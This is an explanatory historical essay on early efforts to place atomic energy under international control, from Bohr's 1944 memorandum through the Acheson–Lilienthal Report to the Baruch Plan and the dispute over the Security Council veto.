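# The Baruch Plan and the World-Government Movements of the 1940s as Precedents for Controlling a Catastrophic Technology

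## The bomb, the veto and the first proposals, 1944 to January 1946

The Baruch Plan was the United States' proposal to the United Nations, made in June 1946, to bring atomic energy under an international authority. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and under the plan it would have given them up in return for working controls. The Soviet Union refused. The talks continued until November 1949 (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*), by which time the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb. Over the same years, a movement of world federalists argued that only a federal world government, not an agency of this kind, could prevent atomic war. At the time, "international control" meant putting atomic energy under rules or an agency binding on all nations, which did not necessarily require a world government.

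### From ore to bomb

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, but about 0.7 per cent is a slightly lighter form, or isotope, called uranium-235. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Uranium-235, plutonium and the few similar substances that can sustain this chain reaction are called fissionable material. Getting enough of it is the hard part of making a bomb.

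A country can get the nuclear material for a bomb in two ways. One is to separate uranium-235 from the uranium-238 in natural uranium. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to sort them repeatedly by weight, which differs by little more than 1 per cent. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, did this in enormous factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The other way is to run a slow chain reaction in ordinary uranium inside a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium over several days. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can dissolve the used fuel and extract it. The Manhattan Project did this at Hanford, in Washington State.

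The remaining step is to assemble the bomb. A small lump of fissionable material loses too many neutrons through its surface to explode. A bomb holds the material in that harmless state and then, in a fraction of a second, either fires one piece of uranium into another (the Hiroshima design) or squeezes a ball of plutonium with ordinary explosives (the Nagasaki design). In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, Leslie Groves (1945), the general in charge of the project, expected each bomb to have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of explosive, and perhaps 100,000 eventually.

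A nuclear power station uses the same chain reaction as a bomb, but at a steady rate, to boil water. Its fuel comes from the same mines and may pass through the same separation plants, and an ordinary uranium reactor inevitably makes plutonium. A government could therefore do nearly all the work of a bomb programme and truthfully say it was for generating electricity. In a November 1945 declaration, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada admitted that military and industrial uses depended largely on the same methods and processes (Truman Library, 1945). Advisers to the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote more bluntly, in a paper the State Department later published, that any nation producing atomic energy for industry would be a short step from the bomb. Nobody had yet built an atomic power station, but hopes for atomic power were high, and hardly anyone proposed giving it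 up.

### Treaties, agencies and governments

Sovereignty is a state's right to decide matters within its territory, including its armaments, without a higher authority. International control would take away some of that right, and how much depends on the form of control. The difference is easiest to see in the hypothetical case of a country secretly building a bomb plant.

Under a plain treaty, governments promise one another not to build bombs, and each sees to its own compliance. If one government builds a bomb plant and the others discover it, they can protest, abandon the treaty or go to war. Governments can also use a treaty to create an international agency with its own staff and specific powers. Its inspectors might find the plant and report it. If the treaty had made the agency the owner of all such plants, its staff could treat the existence of a national plant as a violation in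 itself. A federal government makes law in certain fields and applies it directly to individuals through its own courts and police, so it could arrest the plant's director. The member states would keep their own governments for everything else, as the American states do.

The Charter that governments signed in San Francisco in June 1945 made the United Nations an organization of sovereign states, not a federal government. The General Assembly, where every member had one vote, could only make recommendations to members on matters of peace and security. Only the Security Council could order sanctions or military action. Its eleven members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which held permanent seats, and six others that the Assembly elected for two-year terms. Procedural decisions needed any seven votes. All other decisions needed seven votes that included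 all five permanent members, so any one of the five could veto them. A permanent member could veto enforcement action against itself. It could also block any amendment that would abolish the veto, because amendments to the Charter took effect only if all five had ratified them.

### The first proposals

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and then learned of the Allied project, wanted Britain and the United States to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, while the three were still allies. He saw the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt in August. In a memorandum of 3 July 1944, parts of which Bohr (1950) later published in *Bohr Letter to UN*, he argued that without an agreement any temporary advantage might give way to a "perpetual menace to human security". His proposal would have given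 the Soviet Union early notice, a part in settling the controls and a share in the industrial uses. But as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, he did not explain how the controls would operate, giving no specifics on stages (the order in which each side would give things up), verification, raw materials or what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

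Bohr gave some of these details in March 1945. He proposed that every major technical enterprise, military or industrial, be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts advise a world security organisation on when to permit industrial use. But he had already failed to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill. At Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to an international agreement. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.) They agreed to keep working together on atomic energy after the war, for military and commercial purposes, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

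Roosevelt showed this agreement to none of his advisers. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, nevertheless came to suspect that the president wanted an Anglo-American monopoly, and feared that this would drive the Soviet Union into a crash programme. On 30 September 1944 Bush and the chemist James Conant, another senior science official, gave Secretary of War Henry Stimson an alternative. They expected the American lead to last only three or four years. They proposed sharing scientific information with every country, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and giving an international body free access to laboratories, factories and military sites all over the world. The Soviet Union would thus have had to open its whole country to inspectors in exchange for some scientific information. Bush and Conant made no concrete suggestion about the bombs the United States would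 soon own. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt.

In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. It opposed a surprise attack on Japan and urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground before representatives of the United Nations, because a country that had used it without warning would find it hard to persuade others to trust its proposals for a ban. The Soviet Union would then have seen the weapon as a common problem before it saw it as an American victory. The report also proposed more definite controls than Bohr had at first. Nations could ration the world's uranium ore or, if they trusted each other more, mine freely and keep accounts of where every pound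 went. The report did not design the body that would do the rationing or accounting, and the government did not follow its advice on Japan.

Stimson changed his mind more than once that summer. In early June he described to the new president, Harry Truman, an international committee with complete power to inspect, and insisted that the United States disclose no secrets until control was in place. In July, at the Potsdam conference with Stalin, he concluded that no control body could rely on a police state, and advised Truman to consider how the atomic monopoly might be used to change the Soviet system. On 24 July Truman walked over to Stalin after a session and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but said nothing about future talks. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so the early and frank notice that Bohr had most wanted to offer was by then worth little.

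By September Stimson had changed his mind again. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) told the president that demanding internal change in Russia as a condition would only cause resentment, and that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust. He proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly, after discussion with the British. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs, provided that none of the three countries ever used one in war without the consent of all three governments. A covenant might then share the benefits of later work on commercial and humanitarian uses. France and China could join afterwards, and the United Nations last, because Stimson thought the Soviet Union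 would not take seriously a proposal from many small countries.

Stimson's proposal was the most generous of the early ones on the point that mattered most to Moscow, because it would have frozen the American programme at the outset and given the Soviet Union a say over the use of American bombs. It was also the weakest on verification, with no provision for inspectors. Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith, but thought that embittering relations was the greater risk. He did not propose to hand over the bomb's design. His successor, Robert Patterson, supported the plan in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* and stressed that it did not include revealing how to produce the weapons.

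Bush took nearly the opposite approach in a memorandum of 5 November 1945 to Secretary of State James Byrnes. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, his was the first proposal to emphasise stages, and it had three:

1. A UN agency would spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to basic research in every country.
2. The UN would set up an inspection system, while nations gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants. The most practical and secret knowledge would come at the end of this stage, for commercial use only.
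3. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

The Soviet Union would have gained knowledge at each step, and at the end the United States would have had no bombs. But the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the American stockpile still existed, and then rely on the Americans to carry out the last stage. Bush saw the difficulty. In a supplement (*Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*), he and Groves suggested that the United States go on making the explosive material but store it as bars, for later use in power stations, and invite inspection of the store once a workable system existed. They acknowledged that the United States could then no longer use that material in bombs without a period of preparation. But it could still use the material after that period, and the suggestion did not cover bombs that the Americans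 had already assembled.

### From Washington to the United Nations

Ten days after Bush's memorandum, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, met in Washington and issued the Three Nation Agreed Declaration (text at the Truman Library), which the Soviet Union had no part in drafting. They offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would reciprocate, but would hold back detailed industrial information until there were enforceable safeguards. They also conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against a nation bent on aggression. They called for a UN commission to work out proposals and suggested that it begin with scientific exchange, then survey raw materials.

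Byrnes had wanted to press ahead with the bomb and use it as leverage. By December, Zaidi and Dafoe write, he had realised that it was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets, and he accepted a version of Bush's plan. Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, led the committee that turned it into an official draft. Their most important change allowed the parties to begin a stage before finishing the previous one. Moscow might therefore get information, or even American disarmament, before the inspection system was complete, while American sceptics could see a risk of losing secrets before getting any inspection in return. Like Bush's original, the draft dealt with the American bombs last.

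The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow that month. The Soviets had put atomic energy last on the agenda, and on that subject the ministers discussed only the proposed commission. Lord Addison (1945), the British minister responsible for the Dominions, reported in *Addison to Commonwealth Government* that the Americans wanted the commission to be responsible to the General Assembly. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) record that on 22 December Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted the commission but asked for it to work under the direction of the Security Council. The change mattered because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, while most members of the Assembly were closer to the United States, as the Department of Energy's *Negotiating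 International Control* explains.

Byrnes gave Molotov most of what he asked for. The General Assembly, holding its first session in London, adopted the compromise as its first resolution on 24 January 1946. The resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems*, created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council plus Canada, which would keep a seat even when it was not on the Council. The commission would report to the Council and take directions from it, but only "in matters affecting security", which was narrower than Molotov's draft. Molotov had also wanted the Council to approve the commission's rules of procedure. The resolution granted this but classed approval as a procedural matter, which under the Charter no permanent member could veto.

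The resolution told the commission to make specific proposals on four tasks, in wording that came straight from the Washington declaration:

- exchanging basic scientific information among all nations for peaceful ends;
- controlling atomic energy as far as necessary to ensure that nations used it only for peaceful purposes;
- eliminating atomic weapons, and all other major weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments;
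- protecting states that complied, by inspection and other means, against violations and evasions by others.

The UN General Assembly passed the resolution creating the commission by 47 votes to none, with four members not voting. The Soviet delegate welcomed it as the "first important act of the joint efforts of the United Nations", according to an account held by the National Library of New Zealand. Some delegations had complained in committee that the commission's membership was too narrow and that it would not be accountable enough to the Assembly, but none voted against the resolution. The American delegate had reminded them that the commission could make recommendations but could not compel any state to act, according to the record of the UN General Assembly (1946).

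The resolution required the commission to complete each stage successfully before beginning the next, a stricter rule than Cohen and Pasvolsky's. But it left out the sentence in which Truman, Attlee and King had suggested the opening stages, so all 47 governments could vote for it without agreeing on whether the United States would give up its bombs before or after the inspectors arrived.

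## The Acheson–Lilienthal Report: an international owner for dangerous atomic work

Byrnes had begun preparing for the UN talks before the General Assembly voted. On 7 January 1946 he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to study the safeguards the United States would need. The other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. At their first meeting they decided that they could not judge safeguards without a plan, and the UN commission would expect the Americans to bring one. They wanted people who could work on a plan nearly full time, so on 23 January they appointed a board of five consultants.

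The chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that built dams and sold electricity. Chester Barnard was president of a telephone company, Harry Winne was an engineer at General Electric, and Charles Thomas was a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto. The fifth member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. Oppenheimer supplied most of the technical argument, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe him as the group's leader. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he wanted countries to give up atomic weapons entirely, whereas the Geneva Protocol had prohibited only the use of chemical weapons.

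The consultants visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. At first they expected only to list alternatives with their strengths and weaknesses, but after a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. They revised their draft after two rounds of discussion with Acheson's committee and finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) on 16 March. It soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The government published it later that month as a basis for public discussion, without adopting it as policy.

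### Why inspectors would not be enough

Like most people, the consultants started with the idea that nations would promise not to make bombs, go on developing atomic energy for themselves, and admit international inspectors. The consultants unanimously concluded that this arrangement offered "no prospect of security against atomic warfare".

One difficulty was how much inspectors would have to watch. Under such a ban a government could legally mine uranium, separate its isotopes and run reactors that made plutonium. Inspectors would have to establish where all the material went and what the operators meant to do with it. A government could divert material at any stage and by several routes, and inspectors would have to cover them all. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one diffusion plant, a factory that separates uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through porous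 barriers. They did not explain the figure or give a total for a whole country. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, including where scientists, and probably students, were working, and Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else.

Qualified inspectors would also be hard to find. They would need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. The consultants doubted that people with such knowledge would take a job auditing and looking for bad faith, and thought it might attract the sort of man who had joined the Prohibition squads, which hunted for illegal alcohol in the 1920s. And if the agency did no research, its staff would soon know less than the people they were inspecting.

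The consultants gave most weight to rivalry between nations. Suppose two hostile countries both run plutonium reactors for electricity. Each knows that the other could turn to making bombs. Even a government that does not want war would be tempted to start a secret stockpile, for fear that its rival is already cheating. Every question from an inspector challenges the country's good faith in front of its own citizens. Sooner or later an official will obstruct, bribe or threaten an inspector, or another government will accuse him of it. The consultants believed that no inspection system, however ingenious, could cope with this pressure.

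That was a political judgement, and some of Acheson's committee thought it went too far. According to Wu, Conant and Groves complained that the draft played down the need for inspection, and Conant considered free access for inspectors vital. McCloy wondered whether the plan might help open up Soviet society. Acheson replied that an agreement on atomic energy could not resolve the basic quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union. Lilienthal made some changes, but the tone remained negative.

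Conant and Groves had a point, since the consultants' plan still needed people to look for hidden mines and factories. The consultants agreed that inspection was a vital part of any system, and asked what else would have to change to make the inspectors' job small enough to do.

### Making the activity itself illegal

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking away every nation's legal right to carry out what it called dangerous activities, the steps that lead towards a bomb, and giving that right only to an international agency. If only the agency may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owners say it is for.

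An inspector would have less to prove under the consultants' rule than under a ban on bombs alone. If only bombs were banned, a new uranium mine would be legal, and an inspector who found one would have to follow the ore through refineries and reactors, perhaps for years, to show a violation, while the government insisted that it only wanted electricity. Under the consultants' rule, a photograph of the mine would be enough. They called the opening of such a mine a "red light". An unauthorised plutonium reactor or any interference with the agency's own plants would also be a red light.

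The rule was practical only because every route to a bomb began with uranium. The consultants were confident that no other natural substance could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, can be turned into a bomb material inside a reactor, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium to start the process. They proposed to control thorium too, in case some uranium escaped the system. Geologists told them that rich deposits of both metals formed only under very special conditions, which would limit the areas to survey. But as Wu points out, uranium later turned up in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, so the agency would have needed access to more territory than the consultants supposed.

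If national mines and plants were illegal, finding one would prove a violation, but somebody would still have to find it. The consultants were not quite consistent about whether a country could hide a bomb programme. In an early chapter they allowed that it might conceal even a vast one. Later they wrote that a programme large enough to be a threat would involve so many difficult and peculiar undertakings that it "should be impossible to hide". By then they were assuming that the agency was fully at work, with geologists surveying the world and staff in mines and laboratories everywhere. Nobody had any experience of such an agency, so the later claim was more a hope than a finding.

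### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants named the agency the Atomic Development Authority. It would be a UN body with staff from many countries, and governments would create it by ratifying a charter. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, available online at Atomic Archive, defines an activity as dangerous if it solves one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after subtle alterations. These were obtaining the raw materials, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. The consultants applied this definition as follows.

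| For the Authority alone | Open to nations and companies |
| --- | --- |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry |
| Separating uranium-235 | Running small research reactors on denatured fuel |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | Running power stations on denatured fuel, with some supervision |
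| Research on atomic explosives | |

(Denatured fuel is fissionable material that someone has mixed with another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb.)

The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines and refineries, hold the stocks and sell by-products such as radium. Its geologists would keep surveying the world, with a permanent right to return to any region when new knowledge justified it. It would also take over plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and build more.

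The Authority would even do research on atomic weapons. The consultants thought that a ban on such research would be hard to enforce, and that ignorance of what was possible was itself dangerous. They wanted the Authority to be the first to know if bombs could be made from a material considered safe, so that governments could reclassify it as dangerous. The research would have given an international staff up-to-date knowledge of bomb design, which was one reason for leaving it until late in the Authority's development.

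For permitted work, the Authority would keep ownership of the fuel and lease it to governments, which could pass it on to companies or universities. Its engineers would approve the design of each reactor. In a power station, for example, they might require iron or lead parts that the operators could not remove, so that nobody could insert uranium to make new plutonium. The lease would give the same engineers the right to enter, and their frequent visits to give advice would also let them see what was going on.

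If the Authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If the judges found the evidence good enough, they might ask the government to let the Authority's staff in. The consultants considered this a small enough intrusion on sovereignty to be practical, but they did not say what would happen if the government refused. The only other large-scale inspection they planned was of raw materials. By contrast, Wu notes that by 1972 inspectors from the later International Atomic Energy Agency paid more attention to the processing and use of fuel than to mining.

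Putting development and policing in one organisation was also meant to solve the recruiting problem. Able people would join to build reactors in a growing industry, and would carry out inspections as part of the job. This depended on atomic power growing fast. According to a paper in the State Department records for 1950, atomic power had so far not developed as rapidly as hoped, which might affect how much importance an international authority should give to development relative to control.

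The consultants could have given the Authority all atomic work, which would have removed the need to separate dangerous work from safe work. They decided against it because they thought a complete monopoly would upset industry and cause, to a lesser degree, the same irritation, suspicion and deceit that they expected from a large force of inspectors.

### From a mine to a power station

If a country in the scheme had a uranium deposit and the Authority had built one of its plutonium reactors there, the ore would pass through four places, each giving the government different opportunities to cheat.

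1. **The mine and refinery.** The Authority's staff dig the ore and refine it into metal. The government might have local workers smuggle some out, or open a second mine somewhere else. Against smuggling the Authority has its accounts, and it can refuse to work a deposit that is too hard to audit. Against a second mine it has the rule that any national mine is illegal.
2. **The production reactor.** The metal goes into the Authority's reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium. The reactor also gives off a lot of heat, and the Authority sells the steam or electricity to the country at the edge of the plant. The consultants thought that production plants might be the most dangerous part of the whole system, because the product can go into bombs. Someone could divert a little at a time, or the government could send in troops.
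3. **The extraction plant and store.** The Authority's chemists separate the plutonium from the used fuel. The consultants wanted stocks to be as small as sensible engineering allowed, and denatured as far as practicable. The troops could seize these too.
4. **The power station.** The government leases denatured plutonium and runs its own power station on it. To make bombs it would have to shut the station down, clean radioactive waste out of the fuel, remove the denaturing isotope and build a weapons factory. The consultants estimated that this might take two or three years and yield a small number of bombs.

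Seizing the Authority's plants would be quicker. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend them, since a UN guard could be little more than a token force against the surrounding country's army. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report (text at Atomic Archive) estimated that after a seizure it would take "a year or more" to produce enough atomic weapons to have an important influence on the outcome of a war.

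The other countries' response during that year depended on what the consultants called a strategic balance. The Authority would spread its plants and stocks among nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could take over similar ones on theirs and start making bombs too. The plan's last protection against a cheat was therefore an arms race in which no country had a head start. Countries without a plant would have to rely on countries that had one.

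The need for balance also affected economic decisions. The Authority would have to choose the countries for its big reactors on strategic grounds, even if other places needed the electricity more, and each host would choose only the site within its borders. The consultants were less strict about where the licensed power stations went, and suggested that countries might bid for them. A country with plenty of coal or water power would bid less than one with expensive energy.

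The one-year estimate referred to bombs in militarily important numbers, so a government might have had one or two sooner. It also assumed that stocks of bomb material were small, which soon stopped being true. The 1950 State Department paper listed the great accumulation of uranium-235 and plutonium, at least in the United States, among the developments that created serious problems for implementing the controls.

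In 1946 there was no balance, since the big plants were all in the United States. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report acknowledged that until the Authority had built similar plants in other countries, those countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

### Denaturing

Isotopes of an element are so alike chemically that a government would need a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, to remove the denaturing isotope. The mixture would still work as reactor fuel.

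A large part of the plan depended on licensed power stations using fuel that was unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from these stations would require about one kilowatt from the Authority's own reactors, which made the fuel. About half of all atomic power could then be in national or private hands.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report did not present denaturing as foolproof. It said the mixture would be unusable in weapons "by any methods we now know" unless someone removed the added isotope, and it warned that future developments might change this. It described power stations as a more marginal case than tracers or research reactors. Many readers missed these warnings, and they could not check the claims about denaturing because the technical facts were secret. The magazine Time called the passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and said that only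 a handful of insiders knew how it was done.

Groves called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to answer the doubts that followed. The State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April. The scientists estimated that building the separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had the plants would need only some months. Unless other countries had good reason to think that no such plants existed, they would be unwise to count on even a year. The scientists added that some denatured materials would still make bombs, though far less effective ones. They thought denaturing would probably help within the plan, but agreed that no system that relied on it alone could be safe.

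The statement was meant to support the report, but it also made the warning time depend on being sure that nobody had a hidden separation plant. In June, Baruch told the UN commission that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing. Wu found in 1972 that nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice in the 25 years since.

Later experience showed that the idea works up to a point for uranium but fails for plutonium. Uranium that is only a few per cent uranium-235 cannot explode. But enriching natural uranium to that level takes much of the work needed to reach bomb grade, so a country with a separation plant can enrich it the rest of the way fairly quickly.

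For plutonium, the added isotope is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. It gives off neutrons on its own, and these can start the chain reaction before the explosives have fully squeezed the plutonium together. The bomb then blows itself apart too soon. Even this premature explosion can equal about a thousand tons of ordinary explosive, and designers later found ways to avoid much of the loss of power. Adding more plutonium-240 doesn't make the mixture harmless, because the fast neutrons in a bomb can split that isotope too.

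Without reliable denaturing, a power station that ran on plutonium counted as dangerous. The Authority could have run all such stations itself, but that would have brought it close to the monopoly that the consultants thought people would not tolerate. Or it could have let nations keep bomb material and sent inspectors to watch them, an arrangement the consultants had rejected at the start.

### Unfinished business

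The consultants called their plan "a place to begin" and left many questions for governments to negotiate, such as how to finance the Authority and how to compensate countries for their ore. They also left most of the timetable open.

The consultants' first draft included little about timing except that a survey of raw materials had to come first. According to Wu, Bush, Conant and Groves insisted on more detail. Bush argued that the United States was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets stronger. Groves wanted stages explicit enough to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants agreed that the change had to be orderly, but they feared that a detailed schedule would write distrust of other nations into the plan and make it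 look like an American product. They reluctantly added a general section on stages.

In its covering letter, Acheson's committee explained more specifically when the United States would release its secrets. It would release some information for the UN discussions, most of the remaining science when the Authority came into existence, industrial methods when the Authority was ready to build plants, and the design of the bomb last. The committee estimated that the first release might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years.

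The letter was much vaguer about the bombs. According to the letter, the plan did not require the United States to stop making them when the talks began or when the Authority opened. American production would have to end "at some stage", on a date the government would choose in light of world events. The consultants wrote that no nation would legally own atomic weapons once the plan was in full operation. They listed the existing stockpile among the things the United States would have to discontinue or transfer to the Authority, but did not say which of the two would apply to it, or when.

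The Acheson–Lilienthal Report assured American readers that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have its plants and be in a favourable position. The Soviet Union faced the same difficulty as under Bush's plan of November 1945, because it would have to give up control of its uranium while American factories could still be producing bombs. The Soviet proposal of June 1946 reversed the order and put the ban on bombs first.

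The consultants also did not say how to punish a violator. Conant had told them that this was a matter for the Security Council. Wu records that they expected a violation to lead to war but considered the subject too political for technical advisers. They suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Authority but did not discuss the veto. Acheson and Conant described the plan as mainly a warning device. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose in March to present the American proposal at the UN, did not think a warning was enough.

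## The Baruch Plan: punishment without a veto

Any treaty on atomic energy would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. According to Wu, members of Congress had repeatedly pressed Truman for assurances that the United States would release no atomic information before safeguards existed, and news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada early in 1946 deepened their mistrust. Truman needed a negotiator whom Congress would trust, and on 18 March 1946 he named Baruch, a 75-year-old who had made a fortune in finance and advised presidents of both parties.

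The appointment had the effect Truman wanted. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed to confirm Baruch without a hearing after Baruch promised in writing that the United States would sign no treaty and release no secrets until safeguards existed, and would make no agreement without congressional approval. But before Baruch had met any Soviet delegates, his promise had already limited what he could offer them.

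Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report because he thought it made him a "messenger boy" for other people's policy. He was not satisfied that his own views would count until he had talked to Truman and Byrnes. He brought in the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt, the mining engineer Fred Searls, and the former journalist Herbert Swope. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to stay on under him, partly because they wanted to be free to oppose him in public. Hancock did not want the consultants anyway, because he thought scientists were too unbending for politics.

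### What Baruch's team changed

The Department of Energy's history says that Baruch adopted most of the consultants' plan and made one major change, to enforcement. He also made a smaller change to the ownership of mines, which weakened one of the plan's best features.

The consultants had wanted the Atomic Development Authority to own or lease every useful deposit and run the mines. Searls doubted that this was manageable. Mining executives told Baruch that an international administration would upset wages and be very hard to run, and Hancock argued that a country would never give up an important mine just because it produced some uranium as a by-product. Baruch's team therefore proposed that the Authority have "dominion" over raw materials, a word vague enough to cover several arrangements. In a July memorandum, the United States explained that the Authority would own all uranium and thorium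 once they had been produced, but that nations could keep running mines under its control.

The consultants' rule made any national uranium mine a violation, but Baruch's could allow one, so inspectors would have to check whether all its ore reached the Authority. An unlicensed mine would still be a clear warning, but the change brought back some of the auditing the consultants had tried to avoid. Hancock said he preferred more inspection to international ownership. Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men did not resolve the disagreement.

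The two plans hardly differed on the survey of raw materials. The consultants had made it the first step, and Baruch listed complete information on world supplies among the Authority's earliest purposes. It made sense to start there, since nobody can control uranium without knowing where it is. But the survey would also have removed one of the Soviet Union's few advantages, other countries' ignorance of its uranium.

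Baruch first wanted to propose abolishing all weapons. Byrnes told him that this would be a serious mistake, and Wu suggests that strict penalties for atomic violations may have been a substitute. When Baruch raised penalties with Acheson's committee and the consultants, they unanimously opposed the idea, apparently because they thought it politically unworkable at the time. Lilienthal admitted that the plan was only a warning device, but argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, and that the American people should know how little that was. Among the military chiefs he consulted, General Spaatz supported sanctions, while General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that they would be effective or acceptable.

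Truman sided with Baruch. At a press conference on 20 June, a reporter asked whether Truman's endorsement covered the plan's position on the veto, and he replied that it included all the provisions, according to the transcript at the Truman Library (1946).

### The speech of 14 June 1946

Baruch presented the plan at the opening session of the UN commission in New York. Baruch's speech listed five violations that a treaty should punish:

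- illegally possessing or using an atomic bomb;
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or contrary to its terms.

Only the first of these violations required anyone to have a bomb. Interference was so broad that it might have covered a local official who kept an inspector out of a factory. Baruch wanted governments to respond while a violator was still months away from a weapon.

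Baruch said that the punishment must be "immediate, swift, and sure", but he didn't specify the penalties and left their severity to the nations. He mentioned the possibility of holding individuals responsible on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, where the Allies were then trying German leaders. The penalty against a state might be war. Baruch didn't say so in the speech, but Wu's account shows that he had accepted this in private. A further American memorandum in July classed all five violations as serious threats to peace and left the Security Council to decide how to respond.

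"There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", Baruch told the commission. He stressed that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy. The American delegation argued that this exception would not harm the principle of great-power unanimity, because each state would freely accept it by signing the treaty. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, agreed that the proposal left the Charter's veto legally intact. But he thought it looked to the Soviet Union like an American decision to attack the basis of the postwar settlement.

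Baruch was more specific than the consultants about when the United States would disarm. First, governments had to agree on an adequate system of control, including renunciation of the bomb, the system had to be operating effectively, and punishments for violations had to be in place. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones "pursuant to the terms of the treaty", and ensure that the Authority had full information on how to produce atomic energy. Until then, it could keep adding to its stockpile.

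Baruch's speech did not promise that the United States would reduce its arsenal step by step as control advanced, although a later official history, *The Manhattan Project*, describes the plan that way. Baruch said that American atomic activities would be transferred to the Authority in stages, but that bomb production would stop and existing bombs would be "disposed of" together, after the control system was working. He was also inconsistent about what would happen to the bombs. Early in the speech, he said the United States stood ready to "proscribe and destroy this instrument" if the world joined in a pact. "Disposed of" is weaker, since it could mean giving the bombs to the United Nations.

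### Would the veto have mattered?

Suppose the Soviet Union had signed the treaty and later seized the Authority's reactor on its territory. Baruch estimated that a country that did this might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The other members would bring the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet delegate would veto any action. Baruch thought a treaty was worthless if a violator could block its own punishment. Such a treaty might even be worse than none, because the states that kept it would already have given up their bombs.

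Acheson, the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, broadly agreed that if a great power was caught making bombs, the other signatories would consider themselves free of the treaty. They would then rearm or go to war, however the UN Security Council voted.

During the drafting of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a member of the group had imagined how enforcement would work. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and seize an atomic plant. He needs about a year to make a bomb. The other countries ask what happened to their inspectors and get no satisfactory answer. They go to war with conventional weapons without waiting for the Security Council, and bomb the plant first.

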